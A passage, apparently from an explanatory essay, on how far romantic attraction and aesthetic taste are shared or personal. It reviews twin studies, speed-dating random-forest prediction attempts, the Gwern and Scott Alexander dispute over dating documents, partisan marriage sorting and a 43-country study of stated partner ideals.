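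Other studies also found more shared taste for faces than for art. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* compared five kinds of image and found highly shared taste for faces and landscapes, but strong individual differences for artworks and for the insides and outsides of buildings. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from a large sample of Australian twins, using one twin from each pair. Differences between individuals, including how generously each person rated overall, accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Counted the same way, the Vienna figures are 60% for paintings and 36% for faces. The twin figures are probably higher partly because Bignardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose repeated ratings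 correlated below 0.5, which reduces noise and so increases every other share of the variance.

One explanation for this order is that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while people respond to art and buildings through their own associations. Voices don't fit this explanation neatly. People hear them all their lives, yet *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found little shared taste among listeners when 22 women sang melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and read the lyrics aloud. However, all 22 were classically trained singers, and listeners would probably have agreed more if some had sung badly.

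### Why the same ratings can give different shares

Published estimates of the personal share for faces range from about a quarter to more than half. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as personal. In the Vienna ratings of faces, the variances were 1.179 for shared taste, 0.677 for personal taste, 0.260 for generosity and 0.480 for noise. Each line of this table calculates a "personal share" from the same ratings:

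| Method | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Personal taste as a share of all variance | 26% | 47% |
| Personal taste as a share of personal and shared taste | 36% | 74% |
| The same, but counting generosity as personal | 44% | 79% |
| Personal taste and noise together, as a share of these and shared taste | 50% | 81% |
| Everything except shared taste | 55% | 84% |
| One minus a ratio of squared correlations | 60% | 93% |

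For faces, the 36% is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179). Adding 0.260 to the numerator and denominator gives 44%. The 50% is roughly what a researcher would get from a single session. Someone could use these ratings to argue, with correct arithmetic, that the attractiveness of faces is mostly shared or that it is mostly personal.

The last method produced a widely reported result. In 2015 a team led by the psychologists Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer published a study that began with the face preferences of more than 35,000 online volunteers, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Medical News Today reported the result as 48% agreement and 52% disagreement between two people, after allowing for people's inconsistency with themselves. The team squared the correlations between different people and the correlations between each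 person's repeated ratings, then divided the average of the first by the average of the second. In the Vienna data, the two correlations for faces are about 0.505 and 0.795. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.64, which leaves 36% of taste as personal, but squaring both first gives 0.40, which leaves 60%.

The squared version compares how well one person's ratings predict another person's with how well they predict the first person's own later ratings. This makes taste look more personal, because the person whose ratings are used to predict has individual tastes too. Without the squaring, Germine's 52% would be roughly 31%, close to the Vienna figure.

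The 36% figure is the most useful of these numbers for judging how much there is to predict about one person, because it excludes both noise and how generously a person rates overall. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also excludes both from its measure of personal taste.

The measured share of personal taste depends as much on the choice of items as on the choice of formula. Leder and colleagues, in Vienna, deliberately chose varied faces. With half the spread in popularity, the variance due to shared taste would fall to a quarter of its value, about 0.295. If the variance due to personal taste stayed the same, its share would rise from 36% to 70%. *Facial attractiveness*, a review, notes that individual taste plays a larger role when the faces are alike, as with beauty contestants, or when the judges come from different ethnic groups. The personal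 share may therefore be higher among the people a dating service suggests, if it has already filtered them by popularity.

How much raters agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked had a correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, also found that shared variance was larger for masculinity and personal variance was larger for trustworthiness. People agree more about how a face looks than about the character it suggests, and choosing a partner involves many judgments of character.

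Even when the formula, faces and question stay the same, a small study can't measure the personal share of taste precisely. When 19 students rated the beauty of 66 faces ten times each, the personal share averaged about half, but estimates from only two of the ten rounds ranged from about 40% to 60%, depending on which two were used.

### Agreement about who is desirable fades with acquaintance

Photographs capture only a first impression. *Relational Mate Value*, by Eastwick and Hunt, examined how people rate each other as they become better acquainted. In one study, 129 students in nine small discussion classes rated their opposite-sex classmates in the second and fourteenth weeks of the semester. They rated each classmate's attractiveness and vitality, using words such as "sexy" and "adventurous", and how satisfying they imagined a relationship with that person would be. In a separate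 study, 92 students and 252 of their opposite-sex acquaintances, who had known each other for about three years on average, rated each other in the same way.

| Length of acquaintance | Attractiveness and vitality: partner effect | Relationship effect | Satisfaction: partner effect | Relationship effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 22% | 20% | 15% | 28% |
| Week 14 | 18% | 28% | 12% | 34% |
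| About three years | 6% | 43% | 4% | 71% |
| About three years, without romantic partners | 10% | 25% | 7% | 47% |

The rest of the variance comes from noise and from how generously each rater scores overall. By the measure that gave 36% for the Vienna photographs, the personal share of attractiveness was 48% in week 2, 61% in week 14, and 72% among the long-term acquaintances who weren't romantic partners.

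The evidence for falling agreement is stronger than the evidence for rising personal taste. Over the semester, the fall in agreement was statistically significant for attractiveness, status and popularity combined, and borderline for the imagined relationships. The rise in relationship effects was not significant for either. The three-year figures come from different people, who chose which acquaintances to name. People tend to stay in touch with those they particularly like, so that choice may explain some of the difference between the classmates and the old acquaintances. Eastwick and Hunt separated personal taste from noise by comparing answers to different questions in one sitting, so passing moods still count as personal taste.

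Agreement in romantic judgments falls as people get to know each other, which is surprising because more evidence about someone might be expected to bring observers closer to the truth. In earlier research on personality ratings, agreement stayed about the same. Eastwick and Hunt suggest that romantic judgments differ because people can see the same behaviour and react to it in opposite ways. Two women may agree that Dane talks a lot in class, while one finds it endearing and the other annoying.

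If this is right, popularity predicts attraction best between strangers and less well as they get acquainted. Many relationships start between people who already know each other. In a representative survey of American adolescents that Eastwick and Hunt cite, only 6% of the couples had been strangers before they became involved, although the survey predates dating apps.

A large relationship effect can be hard to predict. Eastwick and Hunt tested whether students especially liked classmates who had rated themselves similarly on the same qualities. In only one of the classroom study's ten tests was there a significant effect in that direction.

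### What twins reveal about where personal taste comes from

Germine's team also had nearly 800 pairs of Australian twins rate 200 faces. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are the likely reason, and a simple estimate of their influence is twice the difference between the two correlations. The team attributed 22% of the variation in face preferences to genes and most of the rest to experiences that the twins didn't share. (Measurement error also ends up in that second category.)

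The 22% estimate is about how typical a person's taste is, not which faces that person likes. The team compared scores that measure how closely someone's ratings follow the average. Two people with equally unusual tastes get the same score, even if one prefers round faces and the other thin ones.

Bignardi and colleagues compared twins' ratings picture by picture. Averaged over abstract images, scenes and faces, the correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Sharing both genes and a childhood home therefore raises the correlation by only 0.10 over that of unrelated people. Doubling the 0.04 gap between identical and fraternal twins gives an estimate of about 0.08 for genes, which leaves 0.02 for the home. The remaining 0.36 of the variance is not shared even by identical twins. Part of it is noise, but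 people are consistent enough in their own ratings to suggest that much of it is stable personal taste.

A genetic test would therefore be a poor guide to someone's taste in pictures. Even if it captured every genetic influence in Germine's data, its correlation with how typical a person's taste is would be √0.22, or 0.47, and it still wouldn't show which faces the person prefers. Bignardi and colleagues estimated a somewhat higher genetic share, between 26% and 41%, for typicality and general generosity, but found no genetic influence on the typicality of taste in abstract images. Genes may also matter more for some specific preferences. In *Evidence for Genetic Variation in Human Mate Preferences*, Verweij, Burri and Zietsch (2012) asked twins to choose between two options for a partner's height, hair colour and other physical traits, and estimated genetic shares from zero to 57%, depending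 on the trait. But the twins were choosing between descriptions, and people may not follow such choices when they meet someone.

The twin results also count against predicting taste from broad facts about a person's background. Identical twins who grew up together would give the same answers about their age, sex, ethnicity, parents' education and hometown. A model using only those facts would make the same prediction for both, so it couldn't explain any of the disagreement between them. Facts about adult life might help a little more, since the twins were 45 on average and had had time to move to different cities and take up different work.

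None of this makes personal taste unpredictable in principle. An experience that only one twin had is missing information, as is Dev's resemblance to someone Ana once loved, and a predictor could use either if someone had recorded it. A program might even detect Ana's liking for faces like Dev's from her past ratings, without any data on where that liking came from.

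## Predicting attraction from traits measured before two people meet

Facts such as age and hometown can't explain why identical twins disagree about a picture, but matchmaking questionnaires ask for much more. Researchers can test whether the answers predict attraction by collecting them before people meet, then comparing the predictions with how attracted people feel to each other afterward.

### The speed-dating experiments

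Joel and colleagues did this with two groups of students at Northwestern University, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. A week or two before the event, each student completed a half-hour online questionnaire on personality, well-being, conservatism, interest in long-term relationships, how secure they felt in close relationships, how attractive they thought they were, and what they wanted in a partner. This produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. Most came from scales that relationship researchers already used widely, so the questions were about as good as psychology could then supply.

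Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates, which made 958 dates in the first group and 1,092 in the second. Relationship effects accounted for 31% to 36% of the variance in desire, compared with 23% to 26% for partner effects and 12% to 14% for actor effects. Answers to the three questions about each date were consistent enough to give the relationship effects a reliability of 0.82 to 0.85, so there was plenty of personal liking to predict and little noise obscuring it. A passing mood could have affected all three answers, but it can't fully explain the relationship effects, because Baxter and colleagues found that these first impressions of compatibility also predicted later romantic outcomes.

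### How a random forest looks for compatible pairs

Joel and colleagues made their predictions with random forests, a machine-learning method built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. If the cases are dates, the program tries every measure and every cut-off, and keeps the question that most reduces the squared error. The first question might be whether the man scores above 5 for extraversion. If he does, the next might be whether the woman wants an outgoing partner. When further questions stop helping, the tree's prediction for a new date is the average outcome of the dates in its group. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, a tree can detect that a certain type of woman likes a certain type of man, even if the researchers didn't specify that combination in advance.

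A single tree fits chance patterns in its sample, so a forest uses many trees, 5,000 in this case. The program builds each tree from a random sample of the dates and chooses each question in the tree from a random third of the measures. Each sample leaves out about a third of the dates, and the program tests the forest on each date using only the trees built without it. The researchers also discarded measures that didn't help prediction, at three levels of strictness.

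To predict actor and partner effects, the researchers treated each student as one case. To predict relationship effects, they treated each date as one case and included both people's answers, a total of 362 measures for the first group. They used separate random forests for men's and women's desire.

| | Variance explained, 2005 group | Variance explained, 2007 group | Correlation when forests trained on 2005 predict 2007 |
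|---|---|---|---|
| Actor effects | 15% to 18% | 5% to 10% | 0.19 |
| Partner effects | 20% to 22% | 18% to 27% | 0.26 |
| Men's relationship effects | −5% to 0% | −3% to −1% | −0.06 |
| Women's relationship effects | −2% to 1% | −3% | 0.02 |

The forests could partly predict how much a student liked others in general and how much others liked that student. Students who expected to be choosy tended to be choosy, and students who thought themselves attractive tended to be popular. But the forests could not predict who would especially like whom. Most of their scores on that task were slightly negative, so guessing the average for every pair would have worked better. Joel, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*, had expected more than 100 predictors to explain at least some of the variation between pairs.

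The last column shows the hardest test, because the forests were trained without data from anyone in the second group. This test used the 87 measures that both questionnaires shared. The published abstract by Joel and colleagues gives ranges of 4% to 18% for actor effects and 7% to 27% for partner effects, and the low ends match the squares of 0.19 and 0.26.

### How much of one person's desire for one date this explains

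These percentages describe parts of desire. To find how much of the whole they amount to, multiply each by the size of its part. In the 2005 group, with the middle level of strictness, the forests explained 16% of the actor effects, which were 12% of the variance, and 21% of the partner effects, which were 26%:

0.16 × 12% + 0.21 × 26% = 7.4%

The figure for the 2007 group is also about 7%. A more direct calculation from the squared errors in the paper, using the average of the three questions, gives about 12%.

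Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the measures using the same students on whom they scored the forests. For the forests that had to predict a new group, the squared correlations imply only about 2%. Even this overstates their accuracy, because a correlation ignores errors in level and scale. Measured by squared error, those forests improved on a constant guess by about 2% for partner effects and almost nothing for actor effects, which amounts to less than 1% of the variance in desire.

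None of this would help with matching, because every woman would get the same list of men, with those who think well of themselves near the top.

### What the check after the date can show

To test whether random forests could predict relationship effects at all, Joel and colleagues gave them the impressions that both people had written down straight after each date, such as how intelligent the other person seemed and how much chemistry there was. The forests now explained between 16% and 29% of the relationship effects, and chemistry was the best predictor.

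This confirms that the relationship effects contain something predictable, but it is a weak test of the method. Reporting chemistry with a date is nearly the same as reporting desire, and participants reported both within the same two minutes. The task is also much easier than finding compatible traits, which requires combining his traits with hers. Chemistry rises and falls with desire, so a decision tree can use it with a single split.

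Combinations of traits are particularly hard to find once the researchers have subtracted everyone's averages. Suppose that people who love parties want partners who love parties, and quiet people want quiet partners. Splitting the dates by whether the man loves parties doesn't improve the prediction by itself, because the women who like him for it and the women who dislike him for it cancel out. The split becomes useful only after a second split by whether the woman loves parties, so a program that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first.

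The researchers partly addressed this worry by testing the forests on simulated speed dates with such combinations built in. The forests detected them and did about as well as a regression in which the researchers had specified the right combinations in advance. They also performed well when the researchers added irrelevant measures. So a few strong rules of compatibility among the measured traits would probably have shown up in the real data, though thousands of weak ones might not have.

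### Why a thousand dates can't reveal many small effects

The first group's questionnaire allows 181 × 181, or 32,761, pairings of one of his traits with one of hers. As an invented example, suppose these pairings determine half of the variance in relationship effects, with each contributing equally. Each would then have a correlation of about 0.004 with desire. In a sample of 958 dates, a pairing unrelated to desire will typically show a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative, by chance, so the real effects would be too small to distinguish from chance.

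A model doesn't have to identify each effect with confidence, since it can add up all its rough estimates. If the pairings are independent of each other, the share of variance such a model can explain is at best

h × (h/M) / (h/M + 1/N)

where h is the share that the pairings determine, M is the number of pairings and N is the number of dates. With h = 0.5, M = 32,761 and N = 958, the answer is 0.7%. The model would look useless even though half of what it was trying to predict was predictable in principle. To explain 25%, it would need about 65,000 dates.

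Joel and colleagues suggest that many traits may each have a small influence on attraction, which researchers could detect only with very large samples, as happened with complex traits in genetics. They also suggest that attraction may instead arise from what happens between two people, so that nothing measured beforehand could predict it. Their data don't show which explanation is correct. Under either one, a matchmaking service with a few thousand customers and no record of how their dates went would be unable to predict whether two particular customers would be attracted to each other.

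### Potential partners who are not strangers

Four minutes may also be too short for compatible traits to matter. People might need weeks to notice that they share a sense of humour or disagree about money. In *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023) followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. Every three weeks, each student named the two people they had met at university whom they most wanted to date, and reported on everyone they had named before. This produced 7,179 reports on 1,065 potential partners. The researchers had 159 measures of each student and 30 measures of how the student saw each potential partner, such as how attractive or dependable that person seemed.

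If certain people prefer certain types, information about the student should improve a prediction that already uses the student's judgments. For example, a random forest that uses Ana's rating of how exciting Dev is should predict better if it also has data on whether Ana tends to fall for exciting people. The judgments alone explained about 36% of the variance in the students' initial interest. Adding the 159 measures raised the variance explained by 2.9 percentage points on average, and none of the 16 statistical tests of the improvement was significant. The paper describes its support for the idea that certain people prefer certain types as "modest".

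The students' traits seemed to explain about 11% of the variance in initial interest when used alone. But when the researchers chose the useful measures from four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, the figure fell to between −1% and 3%. Some of that drop comes from having so little data left for the random forest. The drop still suggests that the original speed-dating scores for actor and partner effects were too high, because they also relied on measures chosen from the full data.

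The traits predicted students' later feelings less well than their early ones, even though familiarity had grown. Interest in a newly named person fell by nearly one point on a seven-point scale within three weeks. No random forest model explained more than 10% of the variance in the students' final reports or more than 2.4% of the variance in change over time.

The potential partners in the study never filled in a questionnaire, so it could test whether Ana's personality changes how she responds to the qualities she sees in Dev, but not whether her answers fit his. The students also named only people they already liked, so the study left out everyone whose traits had put them off.

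Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter (2023), who are outside this group, similarly conclude in *A Critical Review of the Literature* that increasingly complex attempts to predict partner choice from preferred traits have had only limited success. They recommend paying more attention to how people actually decide, partly by interviewing them.

### When everyone in the study is alike

The speed daters were all undergraduates at one university, and their ages had a standard deviation of about one year. No analysis of their data could show whether people prefer partners of their own age, because everyone they met was about their own age. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

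Its size follows from splitting the variance again. Suppose that in the whole population a trait has a correlation of r with desire. On a scale where the total variance is 1, the trait contributes r² and everything else contributes 1 − r². If the people in a study have only a fraction u of the normal spread on the trait, its contribution shrinks to u²r² while the rest stays the same. The correlation in the study is then

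ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.50 and u = 0.30, this is 0.15 / √0.7725, or 0.17. A trait that explains 25% of the variance in the population explains only 3% in the study.

The correlation falls further for matching, because a preference for similar partners depends on the product of his trait and hers. If both sexes have 30% of the normal spread, the product has only 9% of its normal spread, and putting u = 0.09 into the formula reduces the correlation from 0.50 to 0.05. Researchers could easily miss such a preference in two thousand speed dates between students, even if it dominated the general public's choices.

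Range restriction is therefore a good reason not to apply the result to age, education or social class. But it doesn't explain the failure of personality and most other psychological measures, on which the students varied a good deal. More than four fifths of the continuous measures had a standard deviation of at least one point, on scales that mostly went up to seven or nine.

### The dispute over describable preferences

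These studies bear on whether reading about people is a sensible way to choose whom to meet. That question became a public argument over "dating docs", long personal profiles that some people post online. The essayist Gwern argued against them in a discussion of *Anatomy of a Dating Document*, a guide to writing one, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended them on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

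Alexander argues that the preferences people can describe can't be useless, because some are too obvious to doubt. Most people care about a partner's sex, and many care about religion, monogamy and whether the other person wants children. His own requirements when he was dating included an age range, wanting children, compatible politics and being polyamorous (open to more than one relationship at a time). He estimates that about one person in 500 met all of them, but he still found several partners and married one. He credits this to screening profiles in a large city.

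He also argues that the speed-dating study must have had poor measures or a poor test, because self-rated attractiveness and 100 other measures explained only a fifth of the variation in people's popularity. He says that anyone who concludes from it that questions can't predict compatibility should also conclude that they can barely predict who is desirable. This is a fair objection to self-reports, because a stranger's rating of a photograph would probably have predicted popularity much better than the students' own opinions of their looks.

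Alexander's suggested explanation for the null result, that after four minutes people simply chose whoever was most attractive, is less convincing because the students did not agree very much about whom they wanted. Relationship effects were larger than partner effects in both groups, and the questionnaires did not explain the students' differences in preference. Gwern's summary of the research, that everyone agrees on who is attractive and little else is predictable, also overstates the agreement.

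Gwern argues that the study's failure shows supposed dealbreakers are highly negotiable. People who always screen by them never discover this, because they don't date anyone they have ruled out. One of his examples is an ardent vegan relative who has been married to a butcher for decades. If nothing measurable predicts which pairs will be attracted to each other, he argues, success in dating depends on meeting many people, and each filter reduces the chances for no benefit. A flexible model with no signal to find usually scores a little below zero on new data, because it has learned some noise. The forests' predictions were worse than guessing the average, which especially impresses Gwern, but this adds nothing to his case.

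A useless filter does more harm when fewer people are available. Suppose compatibility is pure luck and someone has time for 20 first dates. In a city with 1,000 suitable singles, ruling out half of them by star sign still leaves 500, and the best of 20 dates will be just as good on average. In a village with only 20 singles, the same rule leaves ten. If compatibility follows a bell curve, the best of 20 people is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten is 1.54, so the filter makes the best match worse by a third of a standard deviation on average. Gwern's warning therefore applies mainly to people with few options, while Alexander's experience comes from a place with many.

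They are also partly talking about different outcomes. Someone who wants four children can feel strongly attracted to someone who wants none, and the subject may not come up in a four-minute conversation. Wanting children could therefore be uncorrelated with desire on a speed date, even if disagreement about it could end the relationship three years later. Joel and colleagues make no claim about later breakups. Testing whether such traits predict them would require questioning people before they met and following them as couples, which no one had done as far as they knew.

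### Who marries whom

Alexander's strongest-looking evidence is that people marry others like themselves. He says only about 4% of American marriages are between a Democrat and a Republican. The figure appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Marriages Between Democrats and Republicans Are Extremely Rare*, which found 3.6% in a 2020 survey of 3,000 adults. The Voter Study Group's *'Til Death Do Us Part(isanship)* (2020) reports 6%, also based on what people said about their spouses. *Mixed partisan households and electoral participation in the United States* (Hersh and Ghitza, 2018) found 9% among 18 million married couples identified in voter registration records. Official records avoid the problem of people guessing their spouse's politics, but people don't always update their registration when their views change.

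What matters is how these figures compare with chance. In Hersh and Ghitza's data, 32% of the husbands were Democrats and 42% Republicans, while 37% of the wives were Democrats and 39% Republicans. If these people had paired off at random, the share of cross-party couples would have been

0.32 × 0.39 + 0.42 × 0.37 = 28%

The actual 9% is about a third of that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Dating Preferences*, Alexander withdrew his claim after a reader worked out that chance would give only 9%, and agreed that cross-party marriages are just a little rarer than expected. He conceded too much. The reader had multiplied 30% by 30%, which counts Democratic husbands with Republican wives but not the reverse. Counting both gives 18%, as other readers noticed, and 4% is far below that. (Alexander's correction about race was sound: 10% of white Americans marry someone who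 isn't white, where he had first written 2%.)

Couples share a party far more often than random pairing would produce, but this doesn't show that people prefer a partner from their own party. Gwern points out that nobody can form a bond with a person they haven't met, and Republicans mostly meet Republicans. The 28% is calculated as if a Democrat in Boston were as likely to meet a Republican from rural Idaho as a neighbour. Hersh and Ghitza found more mixed couples in politically mixed neighbourhoods, as one would expect if opportunity matters. The same problem applies to education and religion, since many people meet their partners at university or through a church.

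Couples also grow more alike after they marry. The Voter Study Group questioned the same people in 2011 and 2019. Of the Republicans who had a Democratic spouse in 2011, 22% had become Democrats by 2019, and 15% of the Democrats with a Republican spouse had become Republicans. Some couples who now agree would therefore have disagreed when they married. Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin, in *The Home as a Political Fortress*, found that spouses agree about politics substantially more than they did in 1965, but a comparison of married couples can't show how much of the rise comes from changes in how people choose spouses.

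### Separating preference from opportunity

Researchers can remove the effect of opportunity by choosing whom people see. The political scientists Gregory Huber and Neil Malhotra showed people dating profiles with randomly assigned political details. Marginal Revolution's *Political sorting in social dating relationships* (2012) quotes the results from their working paper. Sharing an ideology raised people's interest in replying by 12% of a standard deviation and their interest in long-term dating by 16%. Huber and Malhotra also found that people on a real dating site were more likely to contact those with similar politics, an effect comparable to that of having the same level of education.

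Gwern's claim that politics has no independent effect is therefore wrong, at least when people are deciding whom to meet. But the preference in this experiment is small. If half of the profiles share the ideology of the person reading them, an effect of 12% to 16% of a standard deviation is a correlation of 0.06 to 0.08, which explains well under 1% of the variance. Chance correlations in a thousand speed dates are typically about 0.03, so a political preference of this size could easily have gone unnoticed among the other measures.

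Later estimates are larger. Easton and Holbein, in *Democracy of Dating*, ran five survey experiments and found political bias well above Huber and Malhotra's figure, though well below that of another experiment from the same period. In all of these studies, people react to a profile with nothing at stake and little other information. They may apply their principles when judging a profile but not when they meet someone in person, as often seems to happen with the ideals people state for a partner.

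Even a small preference can produce strong sorting if it acts repeatedly. Two people have to notice each other, start talking, meet, keep meeting and decide to marry. In an invented example, one cross-party pair in ten gets through each of these five stages, and sharing a party raises a couple's interest by 0.14 standard deviations every time. If interest follows a bell curve, 12.7% of same-party pairs get through each stage, so after five stages they are 3.3 times as likely as cross-party pairs to have married. In Hersh and Ghitza's records, same-party marriages are twice as common as expected by chance and cross-party marriages a third as common, a sixfold difference. On these assumptions, a preference too weak for a speed-dating study to detect would account for much of the sorting, and opportunity and later changes of party could explain the rest.

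Couples who marry across party lines seem to do about as well as other couples. In the Voter Study Group's panel, 2% of people in such marriages had divorced eight years later, compared with 3% of those who shared a party with their spouse. The Institute for Family Studies found that 58% of people in Democrat–Republican marriages were completely satisfied with their family life, compared with 61% where both spouses were Republicans and 55% where both were Democrats. People who expected politics to ruin such a marriage presumably avoided one, so these figures don't show that the difference wouldn't matter to a committed partisan. They do suggest that a dating service that ruled out every cross-party match would reject some couples who would have been happy.

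Alexander also argues that a page in someone's own words may contain information that psychological scales miss. He invents five dating profiles, including one for Hana, an economics student who names the rooms of her house after poor countries to motivate herself to do the chores. Many readers declared that they were in love with her. Her appeal lies in how she writes, which a score for extraversion or conscientiousness would not capture. The forests in the speed-dating studies used only such scores, so their results show that standard psychological scales are poor at predicting personal attraction between students, but leave open whether people's own writing would predict it better.

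## Whether people want the partners they say they want

A dating service can also ask its customers what they want in a partner. Few kinds of personal data are cheaper to collect. In part of the research below, American online workers each earned a dollar for spending three minutes rating about three dozen qualities of an ideal partner and answering questions about themselves.

If Ana says she wants an ambitious partner and Bea says she doesn't care, ambition should attract Ana more than Bea. Psychologists call this prediction the matching hypothesis. Joel and colleagues' speed-dating questionnaires included stated ideals but didn't predict who would especially like whom, though the samples were too small to reveal weak effects.

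### A survey in 43 countries

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) had a much larger sample of 10,358 people, who answered in 22 languages. It was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the design and planned analysis before the researchers collected any data.

Participants rated how desirable 35 traits would be in an ideal partner, from 1 to 11. The traits included "loyal", "religious", "sporty and athletic" and "smells good". The 5,544 people in relationships also named their partner, and the 4,152 single people named the person they knew whom they would most like to have a relationship with. (The rest gave contradictory answers about their relationship status.) Participants rated the person they named on the same 35 traits and reported how strongly they felt about him or her, for example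 whether they were romantically interested and whether they would turn to that person first with a problem.

People with a stronger preference for a trait tended to describe the person they had named as having more of it. The correlation averaged 0.33 across the traits and reached 0.57 for being religious. But this doesn't show whether a good match between preferences and traits makes people feel more strongly about the person.

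To test that, the researchers correlated each participant's 35 ideals with the 35 ratings of the person the participant had named. This correlation, called the "pattern metric", is high when that person is strongest on the traits the participant most wants. People with a higher pattern metric did feel more strongly. When the metric was one standard deviation above average, feelings were on average 0.37 standard deviations stronger (standardized β = 0.37).

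### Why the average profile has to come out

Most of that effect is unrelated to individual taste. Nearly everyone wants a loyal partner (the average rating was 10.1 out of 11), and hardly anyone wants a disorganized, careless one (2.8). People who are happy with their partners also tend to describe them as loyal and not careless. Their descriptions would therefore match a stranger's ideals nearly as well as their own.

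The psychologists Wood and Furr pointed out this problem, called the normative-desirability confound. In *Ideal Partner Preference FAQs*, Eastwick and Finkel accepted that it made all the earlier research with the pattern metric inconclusive, including their own. To correct for it, researchers subtract each trait's average ideal from the participant's ideal, and the trait's average partner rating from the partner's rating, before calculating the correlation.

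In this invented example with four traits, Ana wants a more ambitious partner than most people do, and cares less about humour and religion. Dev is funnier and less ambitious than the average partner, while Emil is less funny and more ambitious.

| | Kind | Funny | Ambitious | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ideal | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Ana's ideal | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Average partner | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
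| Dev | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Emil | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| *Ana's ideal minus the average* | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| *Dev minus the average* | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Emil minus the average* | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Before the correction, Ana's ideals lie 2, 0, 2 and −4 points from their own mean of 8, and Dev's ratings lie 2, 2, −1 and −3 points from their mean of 7. Multiplying these in pairs and adding them up gives 14. The squares of Ana's distances add up to 24 and the squares of Dev's to 18, so the correlation is

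14 / √(24 × 18) = 0.67

Dev looks like a good match. After the correction, the products add up to −3 and the correlation is

−3 / √(6 × 2) = −0.87

Dev differs from other men in almost exactly the ways Ana doesn't want. His correlation with her preferences was 0.67 before the correction because Ana, like everyone else, wants kindness more than religion, and Dev, like most partners, is more kind than religious. Emil's correlation is 0.98 before the correction and 0.87 after it. Correlations over only four traits are unstable, so the researchers used all 35.

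They also calculated a normative metric, the correlation between a partner's traits and the average person's ideals. Dev scores 0.94 and Emil 0.93. The metric contains no information about what Ana in particular wants, so it serves as a baseline against which to compare her stated ideals.

### What the effects mean for one person

The shares of variance in this table are approximate and follow from the published effects.

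| Predictor of how strongly someone feels | β | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the person's own ideals, uncorrected | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fit with the average person's ideals | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fit with the person's own ideals, corrected | 0.19 | 4% |
| The same, added to fit with the average ideals | 0.11 | 1% more |
| Fit on a single trait, on average | 0.04 | 0.2% more |

Without the correction, people's own ideals predicted their feelings no better than the average person's ideals did. The corrected effect of 0.19 is real, and it was almost the same for people with partners (0.17) as for single people (0.19). But it helps little in predicting one person's feelings, reducing the typical error by less than 2%. Suppose a researcher picks two participants at random and guesses that the one with the better match has the stronger feelings. If both measures follow bell curves, the guess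 is right about 56% of the time. That falls to about 53% if the two participants see their partners as equally desirable by general standards.

These figures compare different people, each with one partner, but a matchmaker needs to know which of several people Ana would prefer. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that a match across all 35 traits may explain only 2% to 4% of compatibility (the relationship variance).

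The single-trait effect measures how much more a trait matters to people who say they want it. Across all the traits, people's feelings were about 0.27 standard deviations stronger for a partner who was one standard deviation higher on a trait. The figure is 0.31 for someone who wanted the trait one standard deviation more than average and 0.23 for someone who wanted it one standard deviation less than average. A study would need about 4,475 people to detect a difference this small four times out of five, but the largest of the 35 earlier studies the researchers reviewed had 793.

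Stated ideals predict a partner's appeal better for some traits than for others. Attractiveness had an average effect of 0.42, which stated ideals changed by only 0.02 in either direction. People felt more strongly about attractive partners whether or not they said they cared a lot about looks, so knowing their answers would hardly ever change whom a service should suggest. Being religious had an average effect of only 0.04, but stated ideals changed it by 0.13, so a religious partner is more appealing to someone who wants one (about +0.17) and less appealing to someone who doesn't (about −0.09). Scott Alexander gave religion as an example of a preference too obvious to doubt, and these results partly support him. A short questionnaire would work best if it asked about traits on which people's wishes differ and left out kindness and loyalty.

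Part of the problem may be that people don't know how much each trait matters to them. Participants also rated three other people they knew, so the researchers could estimate how strongly each trait influenced each participant's feelings across all four people. For a typical trait, individual differences in this influence explained about 3% of the variance in feelings, and no trait exceeded 5%. Stated ideals explained only about 0.2%. The two figures come from somewhat different analyses, but the gap suggests that people's stated ideals don't reflect most of what is personal about these preferences.

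The survey's results also varied little from place to place. The effect did not consistently change with individualism, collectivism or how easily people could meet someone new. A smaller, earlier study of 472 people by Lam and colleagues had found a corrected effect of 0.22 in Taiwan but only 0.05 in the United States.

### Looks, earnings and the gap between stated and revealed preferences

Stated preferences measure how desirable people say a trait is, while revealed preferences, in this study, measure how strongly the trait predicts people's feelings about the person they named. The two are on different scales, but the traits' rankings can be compared. Of the 35 traits, "a good lover" came 12th among stated preferences and first among revealed ones, and "smells good" went from 15th to fourth. "Patient", "confident" and "a good listener" ranked much higher as stated preferences than as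 revealed ones.

The table gives average ranks for men and women, where 1 is the most important. Looks covers "attractive", "nice body" and "sexy", and earning potential covers "ambitious", "financially secure" and "good job".

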